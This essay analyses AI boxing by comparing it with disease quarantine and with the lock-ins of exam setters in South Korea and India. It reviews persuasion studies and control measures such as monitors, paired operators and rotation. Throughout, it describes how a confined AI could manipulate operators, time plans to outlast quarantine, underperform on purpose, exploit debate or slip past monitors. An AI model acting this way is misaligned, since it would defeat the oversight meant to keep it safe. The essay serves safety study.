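Kortepeter and colleagues contrast their case with that of a scientist who caught Sabia virus, the cause of a severe haemorrhagic fever, and did not report the accident. Doctors saw him only after five days of illness, and the hospital took another 12 hours to introduce special precautions. Investigators traced 142 possible contacts, watched them for six weeks and found that none had caught the virus. Kortepeter and colleagues recommend questioning staff in a non-punitive setting so that they are not afraid to report accidents. An AI laboratory would need the same policy, because an operator who expects to be fired for being manipulated has a strong reason to keep quiet.

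### An incubation period that the AI can choose

Quarantine works well for Ebola because doctors know roughly how long symptoms take to appear, can recognise them, and can expect someone who stays well for that long to be free of the disease. These conditions don't hold for an operator who leaves a session persuaded of something, deceived by a flawed answer, or carrying a plan to act on later.

A virus cannot adjust its incubation period to the length of a quarantine, but an AI that knows operators are held for 21 days can ask one to wait until day 30 before acting. No such plan shows by day 21, so F(21) is zero and the risk on release is p, the same as with no quarantine. Holding operators for 60 days would help only until the AI learned of the change. Keepers could vary the length at random, but the AI could tie the plan to an event, such as the next vote on its permissions.

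A deceptive answer does its harm when someone uses it. If the AI has hidden a fault in the design of a water pump, the fault will show when someone builds the pump and runs it long enough. Keepers could hold the operator for a year and learn nothing about the pump if nobody built it. They would do better to keep the drawings until engineers had tested a prototype, and let the operator go home.

Persuasion may show sooner, because an operator who comes out excited about a new idea will often talk about it, and a colleague might notice within hours. But influence can also grow with time (the sleeper effect), so an operator could be sceptical throughout the quarantine and convinced some months later.

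Quarantine would in theory work better with BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room design, than with most AIs, because BoMAI's objective covers only what happens during the session. It would gain nothing by timing a plan to outlast the quarantine, so any harm it caused outside would be accidental. The keepers would still have no past cases from which to estimate how long such harm takes to appear.

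### Symptoms that a person can hide

A fever is hard to hide from a nurse who takes the patient's temperature twice a day. Chan could hide his only because nobody was checking. An operator persuaded by the AI could hide a changed opinion even under observation, by giving the answers the keepers expected, and would have a motive to do so if they had come to think that the AI was right and the keepers were wrong.

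An operator who has been deceived, or who is carrying a plan whose purpose the AI has disguised, has nothing to hide. In the formula, these cases are infections that never produce symptoms. If they make up half of all cases, the risk after release cannot fall below half of p, however long the quarantine lasts.

The body usually clears an acute virus, or the patient becomes visibly ill, but an idea can last indefinitely without symptoms. Three weeks of isolation would blur an operator's memory of a long text, which helps if the main worry is the theft of exact details. It would do much less against a short instruction, which the operator could rehearse every night. After release, the operator could pass the instruction on in one conversation, to someone who was not on any contact list.

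A holding period can still gain time, as the scientists of 1964 hoped it would for the Moon. While the operator waits, other people can test the designs, check the facts and look for manipulation in the transcript. If they find a trick on day 5, they can warn the operator and cancel any decision based on it. Because the benefit comes from examining the AI's output, the quarantine should last as long as that examination takes. Examiners who read the same words are also exposed, so the keepers may have to hold them too.

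### What a test for altered judgement would need

Doctors can use a laboratory test to detect an infection in someone without symptoms, as the blood tests in Beijing did for infections that were already months old. The equivalent for an operator would be a test for altered judgement. The keepers would have to record the operator's views and typical decisions before the session and measure them again afterwards. They would also need a comparison group of similar people who had not talked to the AI, because opinions change for many other reasons.

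The test would then have to separate manipulation from learning. Operators talk to the AI to find things out, so a good session should change their minds. Suppose an operator enters thinking a drug is safe and leaves thinking it is dangerous. The operator may have learned something valuable or been deceived. The size of the change is the same in both cases, so to tell which happened, somebody has to find out whether the drug is dangerous.

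The keepers would also have to know which opinions to measure. A test of operators' views on releasing the AI would miss an operator whom the AI had taught to distrust a particular colleague. If the questions stayed the same from session to session, the AI could learn them from operators and avoid changing the opinions being tested.

Even an accurate test would raise many false alarms. Suppose the AI improperly influences 1 operator in 100, and the test detects 90 per cent of those cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 operators, it would catch nine of the ten who had been influenced, but it would also flag about 50 who had not. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged operators would have been influenced. Doctors can follow a doubtful result with a more precise test, but the keepers would have no second test.

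No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to offer a test that meets these requirements. Persuasion experiments usually compare the average opinions of large groups, which can show that a chatbot changed people's opinions but not whose. The keepers have to decide whether to let one particular person leave. The closest proposal in the boxing literature is Turchin's program for monitoring operators, but he gives no figures for how often it would be right.

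Researchers would also struggle to measure the accuracy of a test for manipulation. They can check an Ebola test on blood from patients known to have the disease, but to check this test they would need people known to have been manipulated by an AI. They could tell an existing model to mislead volunteers, but a test that caught all of them might still miss manipulation by a more capable AI.

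## Holding people until the secret expires

A lock-in ends on the date when the rest of the world learns what the person knows, so the keepers don't have to test anyone's judgement or memory. Medical quarantine, by contrast, ends when a person seems healthy.

Let q be the probability that someone passes on a secret after leaving, and V(T) the harm this would do on day T. The expected harm from releasing that person on day T is

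q × V(T).

Vetting, oaths and interviews are meant to lower q, which nobody can measure well. A lock-in leaves q unchanged and holds people until V(T) is zero, after which they can tell anyone the secret without doing damage. The formula covers only leaks after release, not those before or during the lock-in.

### Forty days for an examination

Every autumn, South Korea isolates the people who prepare its university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), which strongly affects students' careers and social standing. In October 2026, about 500 question writers and reviewers and about 280 administrative staff moved to an undisclosed site. According to The Korea Times' *CSAT exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* (2026), they were due to leave about 40 days later, at 5:45 p.m. on 19 November, when the exam ended.

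The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, which runs the exam, forbids the question setters to leave the site or use smartphones, tablets or Bluetooth earphones. They may go online only to look up material for the questions. This connection is a weak point because a setter could send a message out through their choice of searches, just as a program could through the bill in Lampson's example.

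The length of the lock-in varies little. In 2025 about 700 people spent 38 days inside, from 7 October to 13 November, as 김 reports in *38일 만에 퇴소“…수능 출제위원들, 드디어 집으로* (2025). In the previous four years, it lasted between 36 and 40 days. Everyone regains outside contact when the last paper ends, so setters whose subjects finish earlier in the day have to wait.

The 280 administrative staff also have to stay because they live alongside people who know the questions, much as Lampson's transitivity rule would require. Holding all 780 people for 40 days takes 31,200 person-days, or about 85 person-years.

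The setters also stay after their main task is over. In 2026 the finished papers went to the printers earlier in November, and the setters had to write a backup set of questions of the same size in case an emergency delayed the exam. In November 2017 the government postponed the exam by a week after a magnitude 5.4 earthquake, as Asia Society's *South Korea's Life-Defining Exam* describes. During a delay, papers already on their way to schools have to stay secret for longer, and if setters may leave only when the exam is over, they have to stay longer too.

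A backup set of questions that nobody uses is still secret after the exam, but the setters who wrote it go home. The institute could safely use those questions in a later year only if it held the setters until then, so it has to treat the questions as unusable.

### Teachers who sold questions

The lock-in has not stopped people with inside knowledge of the exam from selling questions. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, examined teachers who had received more than 50 million won from private education companies between 2018 and 2022. It found that 249 teachers received 21.29 billion won for questions, about 85 million won each on average, according to Asia Economy's February 2025 report, *Presidential Office*.

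One teacher organised a group of eight who had worked as exam setters or reviewers. By May 2023 they had sold about 2,000 questions for 660 million won, or 330,000 won per question. Another teacher, who wrote exam textbooks for the state educational broadcaster EBS, sold 8,000 questions to a single instructor for 580 million won.

These teachers wrote questions similar to those on the exam and sold them for private lessons and mock tests. Asia Economy does not report anyone getting a question out of the site during the lock-in. The education ministry had already found in 2023 that 24 teachers sold questions before or after helping to set the CSAT or its official mock exams, according to AACRAO's *In Korea, 24 teachers caught illegally selling exam questions to private educators* (2023).

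When setters make sales after the lock-in, the exam paper is already public and worthless as a secret, but they still know how the committee judges difficulty, which kinds of question it rejects and what it considers a fair trap. An academy would probably pay for that knowledge. It stays useful for years, so a lock-in that ends when the paper expires does not protect it.

### Question 23

The best-documented overlap between the real exam and a private one is question 23 of the English section in November 2022, which used a passage from *Too Much Information* by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. Students complained that a well-known cram-school lecturer had used the same passage in a mock exam. Daum's *BAI investigation exposes deep-rooted CSAT 'private education cartels'* reports how the auditors traced the passage. The next table adds the start of the lock-in, calculated by counting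 back the 39 days that 김 gives for 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | A schoolteacher submits a question using the passage for an EBS textbook due out in January 2023 |
| August 2022 | A university professor sees the passage while supervising the textbook |
| September 2022 | The lecturer uses the passage in a mock exam |
| About 10 October 2022 | The lock-in begins, with the professor among the setters |
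| 17 November 2022 | Students find the passage in question 23 |

The lecturer had received the passage from a schoolteacher who, according to Daum, was closely connected to the professor. Whatever happened between them, the passage had reached the lecturer's students about a month before the setters handed in their phones. Guards at the site could not have prevented this, because the lecturer already had the passage when the professor brought it in.

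The institute could have caught it with a different check. Before printing the papers, it could have compared the setters' questions with the September mock exam, which was already in circulation. The auditors found that the institute had failed to do this. According to The Korea Times' *Audit shows 'cartel' between public, private educators* (2024), they also found that officials had colluded to dismiss complaints from 215 students. The auditors asked for a warning to the professor and disciplinary action against three of the institute's officials.

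Holding an operator may not protect a secret that depends on something that existed before the session. Suppose an operator takes a rival laboratory's unpublished idea into the room and the AI turns it into a working method. The keepers of the AI box can hold the operator for a month, but the rival may reach the same method from the same idea.

### What happened when the state went after the trade

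South Korea has also tried to deter the sellers. In April 2025, police referred 100 people, 72 of them serving teachers, to prosecutors, who charged 46, according to 세계일보's *‘현직교사와 문항거래’ 일타강사 현우진, 1심 무죄… “사적 거래 해당*.

The law has been a weak deterrent so far. In August 2026 a Seoul court acquitted a well-known mathematics tutor, two teachers who had sold him questions, and staff of a teaching-materials company. Prosecutors had accused the tutor of paying more than 400 million won to three teachers who had written EBS textbooks or set official exams, according to 하's *현직교사와 문항 거래 현우진, 1심서 무죄…도덕적 비판 여전* (2026). The judge ruled that the payments were a fair price under private contracts, partly because the tutor paid specialist companies about the same. He added that the criminal law cannot punish every improper act by a public servant.

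In another case, prosecutors say an English tutor telephoned a teacher and asked him to get the file of an unreleased EBS textbook from another teacher (서, *현우진·조정식, ‘문항 거래’ 대가로 교사에 1.8억 전달*, 2026). The tutor denied all the charges in April 2026 (정, *'문항 거래' 조정식 혐의 모두 부인…"정당한 거래" 주장*, 2026). If the accusation is true, the case resembles that of question 23, in which the useful material came from the textbook and not from the guarded site.

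The education ministry also began drawing setters at random for the November 2024 exam, which makes it harder for an academy to know in advance whom to pay. The next year's English paper was so hard that only 3.11 per cent of students got the top grade, the lowest share on record. A ministry inquiry found that the setters had replaced 19 of the 45 English questions and that reviewers' warnings about difficulty had not been acted on. 경향신문's *교육부 “수능 영어 출제, AI 활용”…‘난이도 조절’ 해법 될까* reports that an official partly blamed the random draw, which had selected some people whose ability nobody had checked.

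The ministry now plans to review setters' experience after the draw. It also wants AI to write English passages, starting with mock exams for the 2028 academic year. Setters currently take these passages from published books, which the academies also read. A newly generated passage could not have appeared in a textbook draft months earlier, but critics worry that the AI system could leak questions. The ministry has promised to run the system on separate servers.

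An AI laboratory could choose its operators at random for the same reason, since a spy would not know whom to approach. It would run the same risk of picking people who are bad at the job, and operators who judge the AI's answers poorly are also easier to deceive.

### A sealed room that people could leave

A sealed room can fail if the people in it go home while the secret still matters, as happened with NEET-UG, the medical entrance examination that more than two million students take in India. In 2024 the paper leaked after it had left the National Testing Agency, during printing, transport or bank storage. The agency responded with stricter rules for every stage, including a secure room in New Delhi for the people who set the paper.

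The Indian Express' *NEET was supposed to be leak-proof in 2026* (2026) reports that setters and translators left their phones, laptops and memory sticks in a vestibule. The computers in the room had no connection to any outside network and logged every time someone opened a document. Staff had to shred their notes. The room had its own books, refrigerator, microwave and pantry, so nobody had a reason to step out during the work.

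Parts of the paper still circulated before the exam on 3 May 2026. Federal investigators arrested 13 people, including translators and subject experts, and the agency cancelled the exam on 12 May. Officials who spoke to The Indian Express believe the paper leaked at the setting stage. They blame uneven enforcement of the rules after the person who built the system left.

Those officials may well be right that proper enforcement would have stopped people from taking out whole sections of the paper. But even perfectly enforced searches and shredding could not have stopped the setters from remembering questions. They did their work between December and February, so they knew questions for at least nine weeks before the exam, and some for up to five months.

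For the repeat exam on 21 June, the authorities held everyone involved in setting, moderating and translating the paper at an undisclosed site until the exam was over. They also restricted phones, laptops and smartwatches, according to Mint's *NEET-UG re-exam paper setters put under ‘first-of-its-kind’ lockdown* (2026), which relays a Times of India report. If the setters started after the cancellation, the lock-in lasted at most 40 days, about as long as South Korea's.

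A person in a lock-in has to stay from the moment they learn the secret until it expires. India could have kept its earlier setters locked in until May, but some would have waited for months with nothing to do. Starting the work later is kinder and cheaper, although it leaves less time to find mistakes.

### When there are too many people to hold

Group size affects the cost of a lock-in and also the need for one. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of leaking it if they live at home until it expires. For a group of n people, the chance of at least one leak is

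1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is about 1 per cent with 10 people, 54 per cent with the 780 people at the Korean site, and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. Large groups therefore most need a lock-in, but they are also the hardest to hold. Keeping 5,000 people for 40 days would take nearly 550 person-years.

India's testing agency is now trying another method with a group of that size. It has enlisted more than 5,000 experts and translators to build a large question bank, according to Jagran Josh's *NTA Paper Leak Prevention* (2026). Suppose 5,000 experts each wrote 20 questions, and the agency drew 200 of the 100,000 at random for one exam. Each question would have a 1 in 500 chance of appearing, and the chance that any of an expert's own 20 appeared would be only about 4 per cent. Most experts would have nothing worth selling, so the agency could let them go home. It would still have to guard the bank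 and hold the few people who saw the final selection.

A laboratory could do something similar when the secret is which option the AI chose. If a boxed AI ranked 1,000 research projects and each operator saw only a few of them, none would know which project came first. The method does not help when a single item is dangerous by itself, because one operator still sees it.

### Which of an AI's outputs expire

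A lock-in needs a release date that the keepers can fix in advance, a secret that is harmless by that date, and a group small enough to hold. The next table applies these conditions to what an operator might learn from a boxed AI or while working with one.

| What the operator knows | When telling others stops being harmful | Would a lock-in work? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results due for publication | On the publication date | Yes |
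| A forecast of next week's share prices | When the week is over | Yes, but the forecast is then useless to investors |
| An encryption key | When the keepers replace it | Yes, unless a thief already has data locked with the old key |
| A flaw in widely used software | Gradually, as users install a repair | Partly |
| The design of a weapon | At no date anyone can name | No |
| A false belief the AI has encouraged | At no date anyone can name | No |

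Test results are the closest match to an exam paper, because they stop being secret on a set date. Suppose three operators measure a new model's abilities, and the company will publish the scores in ten days. An investor would pay for the scores only before then. Holding the operators until publication takes 30 days of staff time and stops them from selling the scores. However, it doesn't ensure that the scores are accurate. If the AI did badly on purpose to appear harmless, the company would still publish a false score and release the operators on schedule.

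A lock-in would also stop Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle from making its own share forecast come true. If the operators stay inside until the week is over, no investor hears the forecast in time, and the oracle can earn its reward only by predicting well. The operators learn how accurate the oracle is but cannot profit from the forecast. A lock-in suits an AI's answer only if the answer is still useful after the wait, as an exam paper is because it is meant to be read on the day it stops being secret.

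The laboratory can sometimes make a secret expire sooner. An operator who has memorised a 128-bit key can leave as soon as the laboratory has re-encrypted its files with a new one. But if a thief already has a backup encrypted with the old key, the operator's knowledge remains valuable for as long as the model does.

Software flaws lose their value more slowly. If the AI finds a way to break into a common program, the keepers could hold the operator until the program's maker releases a fix. But many users would take weeks or years to install it, and some never would. The keepers would have to pick a date when the remaining harm seemed tolerable, and they would again have to estimate how likely the operator is to talk.

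Holding an operator until the secret expires does not work if the secret is a weapon design. An exam question does harm only while a few people know it and the rest do not, so publishing it removes the danger. Publishing the design of a dangerous virus would increase the danger, because more people could try to make it. The danger may also grow over time as equipment gets cheaper. A vaccine might one day make the design harmless, but nobody could tell the operator when, so the operator would be imprisoned with no release date.

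A changed belief doesn't expire either, because the harm comes from what the operator does, not from who else knows. Keepers can sometimes hold an operator until one particular decision has passed. If they suspect the AI has persuaded an operator to support a larger computer, and the vote is on Friday, they can keep the operator inside until Saturday, but the operator will still hold the same opinion at the next vote.

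## What contact and isolation do to an operator's judgement

A lock-in can stop an operator from repeating a secret, but the AI can influence the operator's judgement throughout it. The operator reads everything the AI writes and, in a design like BoMAI, scores it. If the AI can influence those scores, the keepers learn little from them, and the operator eventually leaves with opinions the AI has shaped.

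### An AI that works on its marker

BoMAI gains nothing from power outside the sealed room, but it chooses its messages to earn high rewards. In the forum discussion of the design, Wei Dai objected that such an AI would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a maximum reward of 1, and honest answers would earn 0.7 per step, for a total of 70. An AI that earned nothing in the first ten steps while it won the operator's devotion would total 90 if the operator then gave it the maximum reward for every remaining step.

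Another commenter concluded that the design could never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be relatively difficult. The commenter also warned that making operators harder to fool would give the AI more reason to look for another way to get the maximum score, but Cohen was relying on the secure box to prevent that.

Cohen proposed changing the set-up and trying again if an operator came out manipulated, arguing that one manipulated operator is not a catastrophe. Dai answered that repeated attempts raise the chance of a catastrophic form of manipulation. If 2 per cent of the ways to manipulate an operator would do irreversible harm outside, a laboratory that abandons the design after its first manipulated operator runs a 2 per cent risk of that harm. The risk rises to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰) if the laboratory instead patches the design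 and continues through 20 manipulated operators.

Cohen thought the true share must be far smaller, because the AI would not be aiming at any effect outside the room. If it were 1 in 100,000, 20 failures would carry a risk of only 1 in 5,000, but nobody has data on this share. Cohen's reply also requires the keepers to notice each failure, and they may mistake an operator who has come to admire the AI for one who has had a productive session.

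Cohen also expected operators to improve with practice. After many sessions, they would be better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, so sound reasoning would become the AI's best way to convince them. Dai suggested that people might instead have many specific weaknesses, which the AI would probe one after another. Practice should help most when operators can test the AI's answers. A cancer researcher can try the AI's proposal and see it fail, but an operator who asks about ethics or the safety of a future AI may never find out which answers were wrong.

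### When one AI accuses another

Cohen also suggested a debate between two AIs, in which each could expose the other's tricks. Dai pointed out that an AI about to lose could tell the operator that its opponent was manipulating them and that they must stop reading the opponent's messages. The operator could not safely check this claim, because asking the opponent to defend itself would mean reading more messages that might be manipulative.

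Cohen proposed that when one debater accuses the other of manipulation, the operator should stop reading and give the accuser a 25 per cent chance of victory. But as Dai noted, an AI caught manipulating the operator would then still win three times in four. A different percentage would not solve the problem. Raising it would encourage false accusations, since any debater whose chance of winning honestly is below that percentage gains by making one, while lowering it would make a caught manipulator even more likely to win.

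The debate proposal assumes that confusing a judge is harder than exposing an opponent's attempt to do so. If that is true, the operator can keep reading while the honest AI explains the trick. Dai compared the danger to a software bug that lets an attacker take over a computer with one message. If people have a weakness like that, the explanation comes too late. He asked whether anyone could verify the assumption without exposing a person to such an AI, and Cohen had little to add. Debate looks useful against bad arguments that an opponent can rebut, but it offers little protection against a message that works as soon as the operator reads it.

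### The AI-box games

Some people have tested a gatekeeper's resistance by playing the part of the AI themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a game around the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", as Yudkowsky words it in his rules. A transhuman here is a mind well beyond the human level. The two players type to each other, usually for two hours, under rules that a losing player summarises in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*:

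- The AI player wins if the gatekeeper types a phrase that releases the AI, and the gatekeeper wins by holding out until time runs out.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so a trick does not count.
- The AI player may threaten the gatekeeper within the story but may not offer real bribes or threaten real harm.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours.

Players may reveal the outcome but not the conversation, unless they agree otherwise.

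According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and Justin Corwin in 26, and the gatekeepers let them out in many games but not all. Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his opponents and set no time limit. Tuxedage, a later player, called winning "ridiculously easy" in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and then changed the rules because he found them lacking.

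These games show that one person can sometimes persuade another to say yes after the second has agreed to say no. They give no reliable estimate of how often this would happen. Even if an AI player won three games out of five, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Volunteers may also be unusually confident or unusually interested in AI risk, and it is hard to know whether that raises or lowers the success rate.

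The secrecy rule also prevents anyone from studying why gatekeepers gave in. Forum readers have suggested that an AI player could argue that a published win would make people take AI risk more seriously. A gatekeeper convinced by this would be releasing a fictional AI to gain a real benefit, so a real AI could not use the same argument.

In other respects the game is easier for the gatekeeper than a real box would be, because the AI player is only human and the gatekeeper has to hold out for two hours rather than a career. But a commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by an AI player who lost, pointed out that a real gatekeeper could think about a plausible argument overnight and ask other people, as the commenter would. The game does not allow this.

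The commenters also described a simple defence, which is to decide beforehand to politely refuse every offer. This suits a gatekeeper, who has only one act to avoid, but an operator who marks answers cannot refuse everything. They make hundreds of small judgements about answers, and a slight bias in each may be enough for the AI to succeed.

### How far one conversation moves people

Controlled experiments can measure small biases of this kind, but mostly those produced by honest argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Evidence about persuasion probably understates how much an AI could influence people if it were free to manipulate them.

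*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

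The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat. The table shows how the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
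| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

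The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as strongly linked to changes of opinion as true ones, and participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

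Knowing the subject helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, and an expert operator might resist better, but the result only weakly supports Cohen's hope for well-trained evaluators.

The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a median of ten months later. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

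### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI might influence its operator gradually, without arguing openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a mild version of this on 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

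Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The 13 points above are an average shift on a scale of agreement, so they are not directly comparable with these figures.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Operators lose much of this protection. Ordinary users may seldom bring up economic policy, but an operator whose job is to question an AI about a proposal and mark its answers will discuss that proposal all day.

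### Analysts who took the agent's side

An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to an operator's work, and its results are less comforting. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked experienced analysts to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of the analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and had to make four choices of method, including how to measure productivity.

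For each choice, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and secretly told the agent to favour it. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Analysts who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed.

Few of the analysts seem to have noticed the agent's influence. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation mainly reflected their own judgement. Analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

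The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and forbade it to mislead anyone. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that the study covered only one task. Following the agent was also not a serious mistake when both options were sound, so the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often analysts would accept a bad option.

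The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured something else. The researchers explained that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the programme.

The results of this experiment and the eight-week trial probably differ because people hold their political views more firmly than their views on how to measure a harvest. An operator who evaluates a boxed AI's designs will face many technical choices like the harvest one, with the AI available to explain each of them.

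### Whether a warning helps

Warning operators not to trust a boxed AI may not protect their judgement. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the AI's, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect, whether the warning came before or afterwards.

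*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. But its disclosure was much more specific than the warning an operator would normally get, which is that the AI may be biased in some unknown direction. Before the chat, participants could read a card that stated what the chatbot was trying to do and quoted its instructions word for word. Keepers could write such a card only if they already knew what their AI was trying to do.

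### What a locked door might add

None of these experiments confined anyone. Participants talked to an AI for a few minutes, worked with one for about an hour, or used one in everyday life. Any claim that a confined operator would be easier to sway is therefore an extrapolation, though there are reasons to take it seriously.

Confinement prevents operators from doing what the commenter on the AI-box game relied on, which was sleeping on an argument and then asking other people about it. In BoMAI's room, the operator has to mark each answer before consulting anyone outside. During a longer lock-in, the operator could talk to colleagues, but they may have been reading the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that friends or doctors might do better. If so, confinement separates operators from the people most able to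 talk them out of a bad idea.

Repeated contact might also stop opinions from fading. Suppose each conversation moves an operator by s points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

s / (1 − r).

With s = 13 and one conversation a month, r is about 0.4 and the total levels off at about 22 points. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, r is about 0.81 and the total levels off at nearly 70 points. The second figure is surely too high, because people who already agree have less room to move, and a second conversation may repeat the first. The eight weeks of covert argument built up no such effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the change to future research.

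The length of confinement matters too. A BoMAI session lasts hours, and the operator can end it at any time by pressing the button. This protects an operator who becomes uneasy, but one who finds the AI fascinating will stay. Someone held for 40 days, as South Korea's exam setters are, would spend far longer away from anyone who disagreed. Keepers could reduce this risk by having staff live and talk to the AI in separate places during a lock-in.

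### Slower answers and standards set in advance

The best-tested remedy is to make the AI write less. Limiting it to about 55 words every minute and a half cut its effect on opinion by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 per cent. Dai had proposed a similar limit on the length and number of the AI's answers. This also makes the AI less useful. At that pace, a forty-page design of 12,000 words would take more than five hours to deliver, and the operator would still have to read all of it to judge it.

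Keepers can also ask operators to write down their standards before the session. If a pump must move 100 litres a minute using less than 500 watts, the AI has less room to argue that a weaker pump is good enough. The Anthropic experiment suggests that a numerical threshold helps, though the researchers did not remove the threshold to test this. Writing down an opinion may not be enough, since the analysts dropped their stated preferences in 60 per cent of the cases where the agent disagreed. Many tasks that need an operator, such as judging a research agenda, have no numerical threshold to set.

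### Pairs and teams

Thiergart and colleagues' security draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in the secure area. A second person helps against persuasion only if the AI does not persuade both. Suppose the AI can get each operator to approve a bad answer 20 per cent of the time, and the keepers accept an answer only if both approve. If the operators' mistakes are independent, 4 per cent of bad answers get through, but if both fall for the same arguments, the figure stays close to 20 per cent.

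Choosing operators with different backgrounds should make their mistakes more independent, but perhaps not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI clearly beat the human persuaders in 45 of them. Operators should also mark each answer separately before they discuss it, because otherwise the AI can win over one operator, who may then persuade the other.

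A pair of operators takes twice as much staff time as one and rejects more good answers. If each operator wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good answers, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve rejects 19 per cent. Both people also remember the AI's output, so both have to pass the exit controls.

### A supervisor who never reads the AI

Cohen suggested dividing BoMAI's room in half. One operator would talk to the AI, while a monitor in the other half watched the operator for signs of hypnosis. The monitor could end the episode at once, and in one version could also set its rewards to zero. The monitor would not read the AI's messages, and would stop the session if the operator tried to communicate with the monitor.

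The monitor has to be inside the sealed room, because nobody outside can watch the session live or safely change its marks afterwards.

This arrangement should catch an operator who goes into a trance or becomes visibly distressed. It would probably miss the kind of influence that the Anthropic researchers measured. The analysts who followed the agent were as confident as anyone else, and many believed they had decided for themselves, so a monitor who saw only their faces would have had no reason to intervene. Penalising visible signs of manipulation also gives the AI a reason to manipulate people without visibly disturbing them.

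A supervisor outside could review the operator's marks after the session without reading the answers. A sudden run of full marks would be suspicious, but it could also mean that the AI had improved. BoMAI's mentor, the person who chooses the AI's messages in some episodes, could help tell the difference by deliberately giving some poor answers. If the operator gave these high marks, the supervisor would know that the operator's standards had fallen. These tests would use up sessions and weaken Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that the AI eventually does at least as well as its mentor, since the mentor would sometimes be doing badly on purpose.

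Supervisors could learn more by reading the transcripts, but then the AI could influence them too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with one model moved opinion 2.94 points (41 per cent) more than a fixed message from it, which implies that the fixed message moved opinion by about 7 points. Reading an AI's messages is safer than talking to it, but a supervisor who reads transcripts also needs someone to supervise them.

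### Rotation

Keepers can also limit how long any one person spends with the AI. If the effect of a conversation fades in operators as it did in the survey participants, about 40 per cent of it would remain after a month away and about 15 per cent after ten months. An operator who worked for one week and then stayed away for ten months would be available about one week in 44, so the laboratory would need 44 operators to fill one post, or 88 to fill it with pairs.

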